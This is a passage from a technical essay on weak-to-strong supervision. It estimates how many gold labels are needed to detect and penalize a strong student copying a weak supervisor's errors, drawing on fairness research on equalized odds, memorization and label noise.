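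## How many gold labels the penalty needs

To measure the error gap, we need inputs that the supervisor got wrong. These are usually much rarer than the ones it got right, and their number limits how precisely we can measure the gap. Take 500 gold labels, split evenly between two classes, and a supervisor that is right 80% of the time. Each class then contains about 200 correct weak labels and 50 wrong ones. If the student errs on 20% of inputs, the standard error of the gap in one class is

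√(0.2 × 0.8 × (1/50 + 1/200)) = 0.063,

or about 6 points. Doubling the number of correct weak labels in the class would only lower this to 6.0 points. Doubling the number of wrong ones would lower it to 4.9.

### Counting supervisor errors

Auditors who test a model for unfairness face the same calculation. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the sample needed to detect a difference between two groups. If e is the student's error rate, p the supervisor's error rate and g the true gap, then the number of gold labels needed in one class is about

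n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × e(1 − e) × (1/p + 1/(1 − p)) / g²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For a gap of 5 points, with e and p both at 20%, n is about 3,140 per class. A random sample has to cover both classes, so the gold set needs roughly 6,300 labels. With 500, we could reliably detect only gaps of about 18 points or more.

The requirement grows as the supervisor improves. The student still errs on 20% of inputs in this table:

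| Supervisor's accuracy | Supervisor errors per class in 500 gold labels | Standard error of the gap | Gold labels needed to detect a 5-point gap | Supervisor errors per class among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 6 points | 6,300 | 630 |
| 90% | 25 | 8 points | 11,200 | 560 |
| 95% | 12.5 | 12 points | 21,200 | 530 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 25 points | 101,000 | 510 |

The number of gold labels rises sixteenfold, but the number of supervisor errors per class stays between about 500 and 630. It is therefore better to budget the gold set by supervisor errors than by labels.

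A gap of a given size also adds less to the student's overall error rate when the supervisor is more accurate. A five-point gap adds 1 point if the supervisor is wrong on 20% of inputs, but only 0.05 points if it is wrong on 1%. If we care only about copying that adds a full point of error, the number of gold labels needed falls as the supervisor improves, to roughly 2,800 at 90% accuracy and 1,300 at 95%.

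Allowing for shared difficulty increases the number of labels the test needs. In Singh and colleagues' formula, that number depends on the gap minus the gap the auditor tolerates. Detecting a gap of 10 points when the auditor tolerates 5 takes about as many labels as detecting a gap of 5 when the auditor tolerates none.

### Guarantees for equalized odds

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, derived general bounds for this problem. They consider a simple test that reports a violation when the larger of the two measured gaps exceeds α/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test correctly separates a predictor that has no gap from one that has a gap of at least α, provided that

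n > 16 ln(32/δ) / (α² P)

where P is the share of the rarest combination of true label and attribute. For an 80%-accurate supervisor and balanced classes, the rarest combination is a supervisor error in one given class, so P is 0.1. With α at 5 points and δ at 20%, the bound asks for about 325,000 gold labels, some 50 times the estimate above. It has to hold for every predictor and every distribution, so it is a poor guide to the actual number. But it confirms how the number scales: with the inverse square of the gap and the inverse of the rarest group's share.

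Woodworth and colleagues also asked how many examples it takes to learn a predictor that nearly satisfies equalized odds. Their procedure trains under a limit on the measured gap, using half of the data, and then applies the correction of Hardt and colleagues with the other half. The number of examples it needs is proportional to

(V/ε² + 1/α²) / P

where V measures how many different functions the predictor could represent, ε is the tolerated loss of accuracy compared with the best predictor that has no gap, and α is the tolerated gap. The second term is of the same order as the number needed merely to detect a gap of α, and it does not depend on the size of the model.

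That result relies on the correction after training, which needs the supervisor's label for every new input. Without this correction, Woodworth and colleagues constructed cases where the remaining gap grows with the number of functions the predictor can choose from. Large pretrained students can represent very many functions, so they may overfit the gold set (see the next section). The theory also assumes a true label for every training example.

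### Training with fewer labels than a test requires

These numbers are for proving that a gap exists or guaranteeing that it is small. A penalty can be useful with far fewer labels, because it only has to push the student in the right direction more often than not. Suppose the true gap in a class is 5 points and the standard error is 6.3. In about 79% of gold sets, the measured gap is then positive and the penalty initially pushes the student away from copying. In the other 21%, it pushes the wrong way. A significance test would detect the gap in only 12% of all gold sets. With a true gap of 30 points and the same standard error, the penalty would almost never push the wrong way.

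Medical researchers make a similar distinction between proving an effect and choosing a treatment. The case study *Smaller clinical trials for decision making* reduced the sample of a completed randomized trial. The main result became more likely to lose statistical significance, but the economic case for adopting the treatment hardly changed.

*Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2017) provides the most direct evidence on small adversarial training sets. Beutel and colleagues used the same census task as Zhang and colleagues, predicting income with sex as the protected attribute. The main model had one hidden layer of 128 units and was trained on all the data. The adversary took that layer's output as input and was trained on a separate set of 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 people. Beutel and colleagues averaged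 ten runs for each setting.

They chose which income classes the adversary trained on instead of giving it the true label. An adversary trained only on low earners can remove information about sex only among low earners, which is half of what equalized odds requires. As expected, the gap between the sexes in each class narrowed most when the adversary trained on that class. Training it on equal numbers of low and high earners improved every measure of fairness.

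Without an adversary, the model was 82.3% accurate. Its accuracy for men and women differed by 10.8 points among low earners and 5.9 among high earners. In most cases, 500 examples, 1.5% of the training data, were enough to produce what Beutel and colleagues call a significant effect on the fairness measures. The effect was still strong in one of the less favorable cases, where the adversary saw only low earners.

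The adversary's effect was much stronger and varied much less between runs when its examples contained equal numbers of men and women than when they followed the proportions in the data. Two thirds of the people in the data are men, and only 15% of the high earners are women. The fairer models were less accurate.

Beutel and colleagues could see these effects because they tested on 8,140 people, 16 times as many as in the smallest adversarial training set. Even that was barely enough to measure the gap among high earners, because the test set contained only about 300 high-earning women, based on the published proportions. If the model identifies around 60% of high earners, the standard error of that gap is about 3 percentage points, half the initial gap.

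*Decoupling Adversarial Training for Fair NLP* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) varied the number of labels given to the adversary on language data. One task was to judge the sentiment of tweets without disadvantaging writers of African American English. Within each sentiment class, 80% of the training tweets were in one dialect and 20% in the other, the same imbalance that an 80%-accurate supervisor produces. The adversary received dialect labels for all, half, 10% or 1% of the 100,000 training tweets. The results with 10% were hard to tell apart from those with 100%. With 1%, about 1,000 tweets of which some 200 were in the rarer dialect for their class, the adversary still reduced the gap between dialects, but accuracy fell more.

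On a second task, detecting hate speech without regard to the author's age, they report nearly the full benefit from 0.1% of the age labels, or about 31 tweets. An adversary can hardly learn a reliable pattern from so few, so part of the improvement may come from the disturbance to training rather than from the labels. Repeating the experiment with shuffled age labels would show whether it does.

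In both studies, the main model learned from true labels and the starting gaps were moderate. Nobody has measured how many gold labels the penalty needs when training on W keeps restoring the student's dependence on W. The fairness results make a trial with 500 to 1,000 gold labels reasonable, as long as a larger set is available to check the outcome.

### Why balancing is harder here

Beutel and colleagues could balance their data because they knew each person's sex and income before choosing whom to include. Here, we need to balance the inputs where W is right with those where it is wrong, and we can only tell them apart after getting their gold labels.

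With random sampling, getting 250 supervisor errors in each class takes about 2,500 gold labels if the supervisor is right 80% of the time, and 10,000 if it is right 95% of the time. We cannot choose labels so that half of them fall on supervisor errors. If we could, a 5-point gap would need only about 4,000 labels by the formula of Singh and colleagues, whatever the supervisor's accuracy.

When one class is rare, W can help choose which inputs to gold-label. Suppose that 5% of inputs are positive and the supervisor is right on 80% of each class. It labels 23% of inputs positive, and 83% of those labels are wrong, so gold-labeling a few hundred of these inputs yields many errors on true negatives. Errors on true positives are still scarce, at 1% of all inputs and 1.3% of the inputs labeled negative, so 500 random gold labels would contain about five.

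### Labeling disagreements

The student's answer is a better clue to where the supervisor is wrong. Suppose the supervisor is right on 80% of inputs, the student is right on 90%, and their errors are independent within each class. Only the supervisor is wrong on 18% of inputs and only the student is wrong on 8%, so they disagree on 26%. Supervisor errors therefore make up 69% of the disagreements, compared with 20% of all inputs. A sample of 500 disagreements would contain about 346 supervisor errors, compared with about 100 in a random sample of 500 inputs.

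A gold set made up only of disagreements between the student and the supervisor cannot measure copying, because every copied error is an agreement. On a yes-or-no task, exactly one of two different answers is right, so the student's error rate on such a set is 0% where the supervisor is wrong and 100% where the supervisor is right. The measured error gap is therefore −100 points for any student whose disagreements include both cases. Since a dependence penalty also applies to negative gaps, it would push the student toward the supervisor's answers, the opposite of its purpose. The gold set must include agreements as well.

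Medical researchers call this mistake "discrepant resolution". It means comparing a new test with an imperfect older one and applying a definitive test only where the two disagree. The US Food and Drug Administration advises against calculating a test's error rates this way, because both tests may be wrong when they agree. It says researchers must also apply the definitive test to at least some of the cases where the two tests agree to get unbiased rates.

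We then have to correct for the unequal sampling by weighting each gold input by the inverse of its chance of selection. Suppose that the pool contains 10,000 inputs, 2,600 disagreements and 7,400 agreements, and that we label 250 of each. Each disagreement then stands for 10.4 inputs and each agreement for 29.6. The expected counts are:

| | Only supervisor wrong | Only student wrong | Both wrong | Both right |
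|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the gold set | 173.1 | 76.9 | 6.8 | 243.2 |
| Weight | 10.4 | 10.4 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| Weighted | 1,800 | 800 | 200 | 7,200 |

Without the weights, the student appears to err on 4% of the examples the supervisor mislabels and 24% of those it labels correctly, a gap of −20 percentage points. With the weights, both rates are 10%, which gives the correct gap of zero.

This gold set contains 180 supervisor errors instead of 100, but it measures the gap no more precisely than a random sample. If we pool the two classes, which are alike here, the standard error is 3.4 points for both samples. The student already answers 173 of the 180 correctly, so the estimate of shared errors depends on only about seven examples. The most precise split, about 437 agreements and 63 disagreements, would reduce the standard error to 2.7 points. A random sample gives 2.8 points if we weight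 it so that disagreements make up 26%, their exact share of the pool.

Choosing inputs with an earlier checkpoint of the student works better, since the checkpoint may still disagree with the supervisor where the final student has learned the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, an early checkpoint that behaves like the independent student above, and a final student that is also right 90% of the time but whose 100 errors all repeat the supervisor's. The final student's disagreements with the supervisor include none of these copied errors. The checkpoint was wrong on only 20 of the supervisor's 200 errors, so its disagreements include at least 80 of the 100 copied errors. If they include exactly 80, then 250 labels from the checkpoint's disagreements and 250 from its agreements measure the gap with a standard error of 3.9 points, compared with 5.0 for a simple random sample.

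*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) uses a related signal, disagreement between a fully trained model and an early-stopped version of it. The paper studies models that rely on misleading cues, such as judging whether a bird is a waterbird from the background of the photograph, which fails on rare groups such as waterbirds on land. The method requests true labels only where the two versions disagree, then fine-tunes the last layer on those examples, which contain a larger share of the rare groups than the data as a whole. With less than 3% of the held-out labels, and as few as 20, accuracy on the worst group rose from 81.9% to 93.0% for birds and from 61.4% to 79.1% for detecting toxic comments. A method that used all the held-out labels, including group labels, reached 92.4% and 81.8%. The disagreement method still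 needed some group labels to choose between models. The study shows that disagreement can locate rare failures, but its models trained on the datasets' own labels, so it doesn't show whether disagreement also locates errors copied from a weaker model.

*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) uses a more refined sampling rule. It labels inputs more often where a model is uncertain, relies on the model's predictions elsewhere, and still obtains valid confidence intervals. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) learns the sampling rule from data to minimize the estimate's variance. One example compares demographic groups using breast cancer subtypes predicted from tissue images.

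Such rules depend on good measures of uncertainty. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor ones can produce very noisy estimates. Copied errors make this more likely, because the student and the supervisor may both be confident and wrong. Suppose a rule labels confident agreements with a probability of only 0.5%, so that each labeled one has a weight of 200. Finding a single shared error among them would then add 200 to the estimated number of shared errors, which is as many as the pool of 10,000 above actually contains. Giving every input a reasonable minimum chance of selection limits this problem.

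### What more weak labels cannot replace

Some fairness problems can be solved partly with unlabeled data. In *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification*, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) consider equal opportunity, the half of equalized odds that concerns the class Y = 1. They use labeled data to estimate the probability that Y = 1 for each input, and unlabeled data to set a separate cutoff for each group to minimize the estimated gap in true positive rates. They prove that the true gap goes to zero as both datasets grow.

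The weak-labeled pool could serve as the unlabeled data, but the method first needs a good estimate of Y for inputs without gold labels. Anyone who had such an estimate could use it in place of the student. Using the student's own output as the estimate would count the student's errors as correct answers.

Li and Cai work out exactly what is missing for a different pair of questions: whether a student has improved on its supervisor, and how to weight several supervisors. For squared error and a single supervisor, the first question comes down to

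supervisor's error − student's error = E[W²] − E[S²] − 2E[Y(W − S)]

The pool supplies the first two terms. Only the last term requires gold labels, and inputs where the student and supervisor agree (W = S) contribute nothing to it. Gold labels on the inputs where they disagree are therefore enough to determine whether the student is better than its supervisor, but not whether it copies the supervisor.

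With several supervisors, the missing information is still just a few averages like this one. One set of averages determines whether a student trained on a weighted mixture of the supervisors' labels is better than the mixture itself. Another set determines the best weights, and knowing the first set isn't always enough to work it out.

The number of gold labels needed depends on how hard these averages are to estimate, not on the size of the student's representation. The number needed to tell whether a student has improved grows with the square of the ratio of noise to margin, so halving the margin quadruples it. In simulations, Li and Cai required a 90% chance of getting every such comparison right. When the comparisons all depended on the same missing average, about 100 to 110 gold labels were enough, whether there were 2 comparisons or 256. When they depended on unrelated averages, the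 number of labels needed rose from 175 to 749.

The expected excess error from choosing the weights is at most v²d/n, where n is the number of gold labels, v² bounds the average squared size of the part of the gold labels that is not already known, and d is at most the number of supervisors minus one. With five supervisors and 500 gold labels, this is at most 0.008v². Li and Cai also proved a lower bound of the same form, so no other method of choosing the weights could improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Combining weak and gold labels beats every method that uses only gold labels when gold labels are few relative to the complexity of the task and the best mixture of supervisors captures most of the truth.

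These results assume squared error and a linear student, such as ridge regression on fixed features, with the same learning rule for every supervisor. Fine-tuning a whole language model violates the linearity assumption, and all the experiments use synthetic data. Li and Cai also do not analyze the error gap, which needs many more labels in the examples above because it depends on rare shared errors.

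Their analysis of random gold labels identifies a risk that also applies to the gap. A random sample of n inputs may completely miss a rare kind of input. If such inputs make up a share p of the pool, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, if the supervisor is consistently wrong on a topic that accounts for 0.2% of inputs, 500 random gold labels have a 37% chance of containing no example of it.

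## Whether the penalty holds on inputs without gold labels

The penalty is applied to a few hundred gold inputs, but it is meant to change how the student answers all the others. A student can avoid the penalty on the gold inputs and still copy the supervisor elsewhere, because it has memorized the gold inputs or because they differ from the rest. With estimated true labels, the penalty could be applied to the whole pool, but errors in the estimates can make the penalty favor the wrong student.

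### Memorized gold inputs

Suppose there are 500 gold inputs and 20,000 others, and the supervisor is right on 80% of both. A large student could give the correct answer on every gold input and the supervisor's label on every other input. On the gold set, S = Y, so S does not vary within a class and contains no information about W beyond what is in Y. The error gap, the conditional dependence and the gradient of the penalty are therefore all zero. On the other 20,000 inputs, where the student copies the supervisor, the error gap is 100 points.

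The training objective favors the memorizing student over a perfect one. If training also fits the weak labels of the gold inputs, the memorizing student matches 20,400 of the 20,500 weak labels, or 99.5%, while a perfect student matches 80%. Neither incurs a penalty. The earlier argument that the perfect student fits best does not apply, because it requires independence on all the inputs where we measure the fit. If training leaves the gold inputs out of the weak-label loss, the student can avoid the penalty by outputting 0.5 on every gold input.

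Whether a student ends up in this state depends on how easily it memorizes. It has to learn only about 100 exceptions, which are the gold inputs that the supervisor mislabeled, and each one appears many times during training.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the gold labels leads directly to the same state. Once the student has learned the label of every gold input, a penalty on those inputs no longer corrects anything. The same gold labels therefore cannot be used for both fine-tuning and the penalty, and splitting them leaves fewer for each. Fitting the weak labels does not remove the penalty, since a student that reproduces W on the gold set incurs the largest penalty.

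Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) saw a penalty vanish in this way in a fairness experiment, reported in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*. They trained image classifiers to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 6% of the blond people were men, and the classifiers missed blond hair far more often in men than in women. A penalty called MinDiff compared the distributions of a classifier's outputs for the two groups, much as a kernel penalty does within one true class.

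In a small network that could not fit all the training data, the strongest penalty reduced the gap between the sexes on test images from 48.8 to 37.1 points. In the largest network, the gap went from 42.5 to 41.6 points, which is within the experiment's uncertainty. A large network fitted the training data perfectly after about 20,000 steps. Its gap on the training images was then zero, so the penalty had no further effect, although a large gap remained on new images. Veldanda and colleagues call this an "illusion of fairness" and expect it with any penalty based on differences in errors.

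Preventing the network from fitting its training data perfectly helped. Veldanda and colleagues tried stopping training early, penalizing large weights, and "flooding", which reverses the direction of training whenever the main loss falls below a set level. They then adjusted each group's cutoff to bring the gap within 10 points and compared the remaining error rates. For the largest network, the error was 6.07% with the penalty alone, 4.70% with early stopping added, and 4.67% with flooding added. With early stopping, raising the penalty weight from 0.5 to 1.5 reduced the error from 5.45% to 4.70%, so the penalty contributed once the network no longer fitted all its training data. Flooding helped much less on a second dataset, of birds.

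A theorem in *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) explains why a better penalty may not solve the problem. It concerns linear classifiers with far more input dimensions than training examples. Each input contains a signal of the true class, a misleading signal whose strength differs between two groups, and noise. In some such problems, every learning method that fits all the training data with some margin will almost certainly rely on the misleading signal. If that signal changes, the resulting classifier can do no better than chance. A classifier that fits the data and ignores the misleading signal exists, but the training data do not contain enough information to find it.

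A two-stage method succeeds on the same problems. It first fits a separate classifier to each group on half of the data. It then uses the other half to choose two weights for combining the classifiers, requiring the groups to receive equal average scores within one true class. The second stage cannot memorize hundreds of examples because it fits only these two weights. On the bird images, a fairness penalty in the second stage reduced the gap in missed cases by 20% on average at every model size, even though this test reused the same data in both stages. With ordinary training, the penalty stopped working once the model was large enough to fit all the training data.

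These models all learned from true labels. The equivalent for a student would be to train it on weak labels, freeze most of it, and let the penalty adjust only a few parameters. This makes memorization harder but also limits how much copying the penalty can undo. However, *FIFA* (2022) reports that fairness generalizes poorly in models of all sizes, including small ones, when the data are imbalanced.

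### Enforcing the condition on separate data

*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) proposed a more general remedy, which treats training as a game between two players with independent datasets. One player fits the model on the training data, minimizing the error plus a weighted penalty for each constraint. The other checks the constraints on validation data and raises the weight of any constraint the model violates there. The model has little opportunity to memorize the validation data, because those data influence it only through these few weights.

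Their main theorem has two parts. First, a model's constraint violation on validation data is, with high probability, close to its violation on new data from the same distribution. The bound on this difference depends on the number of constraints and the size of the validation set, but not on the size of the model. Second, the violation is also close to zero if some model satisfies every constraint by a margin and the measurement errors on both datasets are small enough relative to that margin.

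The theorem covers an idealized algorithm that finds a nearly optimal model for every choice of weights and returns a random mixture of models. Its numerical guarantee is also loose. For the two error gaps of a student with an 80%-accurate supervisor, the formula requires a few thousand validation labels to guarantee a difference of less than 100 points.

The experiments used a simplified algorithm without a guarantee. The table shows averages over 100 runs for small neural networks on two tasks. The constraint for the census income task was a form of demographic parity. The constraint for the reoffending task limited how far any group's rate of correct positive predictions could exceed the overall rate.

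| Task | Constraint enforced on | Test error | Violation on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Nothing | 15.6% | 0.075 |
| Census income | The training data | 15.6% | 0.011 |
| Census income | Separate data | 16.9% | 0.005 |
| Reoffending | Nothing | 35.3% | 0.046 |
| Reoffending | The training data | 35.3% | 0.038 |
| Reoffending | Separate data | 37.8% | 0.004 |

The reoffending results resemble the memorization problem. Without the constraint, the network's violation was 0.004 on the training data and 0.046 on the test data. Enforcing the constraint on the training data changed little because the network nearly satisfied it there anyway. Enforcing it on separate data removed most of the violation but raised the error by 2.5 points, at least partly because the network trained on half as many examples. On a third task, matching business listings, using separate data made no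 difference.

Xue, Sun and Yurochkin found smaller benefits in a later comparison, *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023), which measured how often a constraint holds on new data rather than the average size of the violation. They proved that if training enforces a constraint exactly on a sample, the constraint fails on the whole population about half the time, even with a very large sample. This happens because training pushes the model to the limit, where sampling error is equally likely to put the true value on either side.

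On the census data, the method of Cotter and colleagues made the constraint hold only slightly more often than this, and accuracy varied more between runs. The two findings are compatible because Xue and colleagues used logistic regression, which has little capacity to memorize, while Cotter and colleagues deliberately chose networks that overfit. A large student is more like those networks than like logistic regression.

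Xue and colleagues' solution adds a safety margin, roughly a multiple of the standard error. Making the constraint hold 95% of the time raised the error rate on the census task by about 2 points. For a student with 500 gold labels and a standard error of about 6 points in each class, the margin would be about 10 points, so 95% confidence that the gap in a class is below 15 points would require a measured gap of at most about 5. The guarantee also assumes a fixed model and a growing sample, so it does not cover a student that can memorize the gold set.

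To apply the two-player method to weak labels, we would split the gold set, using one part to compute the penalty and the other to set its weight λ. This reveals memorization but may not fix it. If the student has memorized the first part, its penalty there is zero, so raising λ has no effect and the gap on the second part stays large. The method therefore needs to be combined with something that prevents memorization, such as early stopping or a limit on how many of the student's weights the penalty can change.

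### Gold labels from easier inputs

All these guarantees assume that the gold inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the student will face. But gold labels tend to exist where experts can check the answer, and the supervisor may make different kinds of errors on other inputs. It might make random slips in a short calculation but apply a consistent misconception throughout a long proof. The misconception is easier for a student to learn because it follows a pattern.

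Suppose that experts can check half of 10,000 inputs. The supervisor is right on 90% of the checkable inputs and 60% of the others. The student errs independently on 5% of the checkable inputs and copies every label on the rest:

| Inputs | Supervisor wrong | Student wrong on these | Supervisor right | Student wrong on these | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 500 | 25 | 4,500 | 225 | 0 |
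| Not checkable | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 100 points |
| All | 2,500 | 2,025 | 7,500 | 225 | 78 points |

On a gold set drawn from the checkable inputs, the student would show 95% accuracy and no dependence on the weak supervisor, but it is right on only 77.5% of all inputs. Adding more gold labels from the checkable inputs would only reproduce this misleading result. Weighting the gold inputs to resemble the pool does not help either, because weighting cannot make up for a kind of input that the gold set lacks entirely.

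A gold set of only easy inputs would also miss the gap that shared difficulty creates once we combine easy and hard inputs.

Some changes in the inputs leave the error gaps unchanged. If the classes become more or less common but the inputs within each class stay the same, S and W keep the same relationship within each class. Independence can also protect the student's accuracy when the supervisor becomes less reliable. Suppose the supervisor's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, while each student's error rates on the inputs the supervisor gets right and on those it gets wrong stay the same. The independent student from the second section remains 90% accurate, while the partial copier, which repeats half of the supervisor's errors, falls from 90% to 80%.

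In the linear model of Wald and colleagues, this protection is exact. A classifier satisfies equalized odds across the groups only if it ignores the misleading signal, so its error rate stays the same when that signal changes. But this depends on the assumption that nothing else changes, which the student in the table breaks by treating the two kinds of input differently.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how to combine clean labels from one setting with biased weak labels from another. In its model, a hidden concept determines how to answer an input, and the two settings differ in how common each concept is. The clean labels are therefore correct but reflect the wrong mix of concepts, while the weak labels reflect the right mix but contain the supervisor's errors.

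There is a proof that, under these assumptions, training on a weighted combination of both sources generally does not approach the right answers, even with unlimited data. Another method, label refinement, has the strong model read the weak labels and write improved ones. This can reduce the bias but usually leaves some of it.

A third procedure does approach the right answers. It learns from the clean data how to answer under each concept, and from the weak data how common each concept is in the new setting. It combines the two by matching concepts across settings. This works if the supervisor treats each concept similarly in both settings and clearly differently from the other concepts.

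Somerstep and colleagues call the procedure idealized and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. They tested a simple version by teaching GPT-4o-mini to adopt a persona, with smaller models supplying the weak labels. Training on the weak labels made the model's answers less accurate. The idealized procedure transferred the persona and kept the answers accurate, while refinement kept them accurate but transferred the persona only partly.

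Their analysis does not directly cover a move from easy to hard inputs, because it assumes the same inputs in both settings. But a conditional adversary needs a similar link between settings. Its penalty helps on unchecked inputs only if the student depends on the supervisor there in much the same way as on the gold set, so that removing the dependence on the gold set also removes it on the unchecked inputs. Learned scores for how far to trust each weak label raise the same question when researchers apply them to a new benchmark.

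The most direct solution is to obtain some gold labels for hard inputs, even if each one takes much longer to get. Experts might spend days on a few problems, or researchers might wait for events that settle a forecast. Researchers could also limit the supervisor's time, so that it makes mistakes on problems that experts can still check. But mistakes made in a hurry may differ from mistakes on problems beyond the supervisor's ability.

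### Estimated true labels

Memorization would be a smaller problem if the penalty could use all 20,000 inputs in the pool. This requires an estimate of the true label, Ŷ, for each of them. The two estimates already available do not work:

- If Ŷ = W, then W does not vary once we know Ŷ, so I(S;W|Ŷ) = 0 for every student, including an imitator.
- If Ŷ = S, then S does not vary once we know Ŷ, so the conditional dependence is again zero for every student.

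Using only the inputs where the student and the supervisor agree, and treating their shared answer as the true label, fails for both reasons. The label estimate has to use information from another source, such as a different model or a classifier trained on the gold set.

The argument in the second section holds for any label used in place of Y, including an outside estimate Ŷ. If the penalty requires S and W to be independent given Ŷ, no student that satisfies it can fit the weak labels better than Ŷ does. The penalty therefore encourages the student to reproduce the estimate, including its errors.

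The next table shows the error gap we would measure if the estimated labels were right 90% of the time and the supervisor 80%, with balanced classes. In one case, the estimate's errors are random. In the other, they are all errors that the supervisor also makes, as might happen if the estimate came from a similar model. The partial copier repeats half of the supervisor's errors, chosen independently of the estimate's errors.

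| Student | Gap with true labels | Gap with random errors in Ŷ | Gap with errors in Ŷ shared with the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 100 points | 100 points | 100 points |
| Partial copier | 50 points | 64 points | 44 points |
| Independent student, 90% accurate | 0 | 22 points | −9 points |
| Perfect student | 0 | 28 points | −11 points |

The estimates still distinguish heavy copying from no copying, but they penalize the perfect student more than the independent student that errs on 10% of inputs. A student that reproduces the estimate has a measured gap of zero in both cases. If the estimate shares the supervisor's errors, that student's true gap is 50 points.

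Fairness researchers have studied the same problem with errors in outcome labels. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) gives an example with two groups, in which one group's labels are correct and a quarter of the other's are wrong. A classifier that finds half of the positive cases in each group according to the recorded labels actually finds half in the first group and two thirds in the second. On real data, enforcing equal rates while ignoring the label errors sometimes produced classifiers that could not tell the classes apart.

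In weak-to-strong training, the two groups are the inputs that the supervisor labels 1 and those it labels 0. Estimating Y equally accurately in both groups is not enough. The random errors in the table were equally common in both, and they still produced a gap of 28 points for the perfect student. This happens because 80% of the inputs in one group have Y = 1, compared with 20% in the other, so an estimate of Y = 1 is much less likely to be correct in the second group.

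Wang and colleagues correct for label errors by estimating how common they are in each group, then adjusting both the training loss and the fairness constraint. A gold set could supply these error rates. Take the independent student and the inputs with W = 0. Let a be the share of inputs with Y = 1 on which the student answers 1, and b the same share for Y = 0. With random errors in the estimate, the student's rates of answering 1 are mixtures of a and b:

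where Ŷ = 1: 0.69a + 0.31b = 0.65

where Ŷ = 0: 0.03a + 0.97b = 0.12

The right-hand sides come from the pool and the mixing proportions from the gold set. Solving the equations gives a ≈ 0.9 and b ≈ 0.1, which are the student's true rates. The same calculation for W = 1 gives the same rates, so the corrected gap is zero.

This correction estimates only a few numbers from the gold set, so there is less to memorize. But it assumes that the student and the estimate err independently within each combination of Y and W. If both are language models with the same misconceptions, their shared errors look like correct answers. The gold set would also have to resemble the pool, which raises the problem of hard inputs again.

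More research exists on the reverse case, where the true outcome is known and the protected attribute is missing. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, calculate the largest true violation that is consistent with a predicted attribute. If the groups and classes are balanced and the attribute predictor is wrong for 5% of people, equally often in each direction, their formula allows a true gap of up to 20 points even when the measured gap is zero. They also prove that a classifier that is fair with respect to the predicted attribute has the best worst-case guarantee if the predictor's two kinds of error are equally common. Otherwise, a classifier with some measured unfairness has a better guarantee.

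Mistakes in the attribute W do less damage than mistakes in the true label Y. A perfect student's output does not vary within a true class, so its error gap stays zero however badly we record W, but mistakes in Y can give the same student a large gap. Weak-to-strong training is the harder case because the missing label is Y.

### A test on held-out gold labels

Part of the test for copying needs no additional gold labels. If the gold inputs are a random sample of the pool, the student should agree with the supervisor about as often on them as on new inputs from the same source. The memorizing student agrees with the supervisor on 80% of the gold inputs and 100% of new ones. With 500 gold inputs, sampling error is about 2 points, so a 20-point gap would be obvious. Very high agreement on hard inputs is also a warning, because a student that agrees with every weak label has copied every mistake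 among them.

The rest of the test requires gold labels that played no part in training, in setting the penalty weight or in deciding when to stop. They should include both easy and hard inputs, classified by something other than the supervisor's confidence, such as how long experts needed to check them. After training, we would freeze the student and count its errors by true class, difficulty and whether the supervisor was right. The results help to locate the failure:

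| Gap on gold inputs used in training | Gap on held-out easy inputs | Gap on held-out hard inputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Large | The penalty was too weak |
| Small | Large | Large | The student memorized the gold inputs |
| Small | Small | Large | The penalty does not carry over to hard inputs |
| Small | Small | Small | The penalty holds on inputs like these |

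A large gap on hard inputs can also arise because the inputs are hard for both the student and the supervisor, so it helps to compare the student with one trained on the same weak labels without the penalty. If the penalty works, the penalized student should have a smaller gap and be no less accurate.

When the student outputs probabilities or text, counting errors can miss some of its dependence on the supervisor, so we would also train a new adversary on one part of the held-out data and test it on the other, as described earlier. Easy and hard inputs need separate adversaries, because one trained only on easy inputs may not detect a different pattern of copying on hard ones. We can then swap the two parts and average the results, so that every held-out label contributes to the measurement.

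Hard inputs cost more to label, but the supervisor makes more errors on them, so the same number of labels gives a more precise estimate of the gap between the student's error rates where the supervisor is wrong and where it is right. Suppose we have 250 held-out labels each for easy and hard inputs, and the supervisor is right on 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. If the student errs on 10% of both, independently of the supervisor, and we pool the two label classes, the standard error of the gap is about 6 points for easy inputs and 4 points for hard ones. We can't measure the gap on inputs that no expert can check, so we would have to infer the student's behavior there from the hardest inputs that experts can check.

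## Other uses of the same gold labels

There are simpler ways to use a few hundred gold labels than to train a conditional adversary. We can train the student on them, use them to decide when to stop training, or use them to learn which weak labels to trust. The adversarial penalty is worth adding only if it improves the student more than these methods do with the same labels.

At first sight, a dependence penalty gets less out of the gold labels than training on them directly. The independent student and the partial copier from the second section both err on 10% of inputs. Training on gold labels pushes both to correct every error in the gold set, whereas the penalty acts only on the partial copier. Any advantage of the penalty must come from generalization. It discourages the student from relying on whatever predicts W, and that single change may carry over to new inputs better than a few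 hundred separate corrections do. No published experiment appears to have compared the two methods.

### Weak labels first, then gold labels

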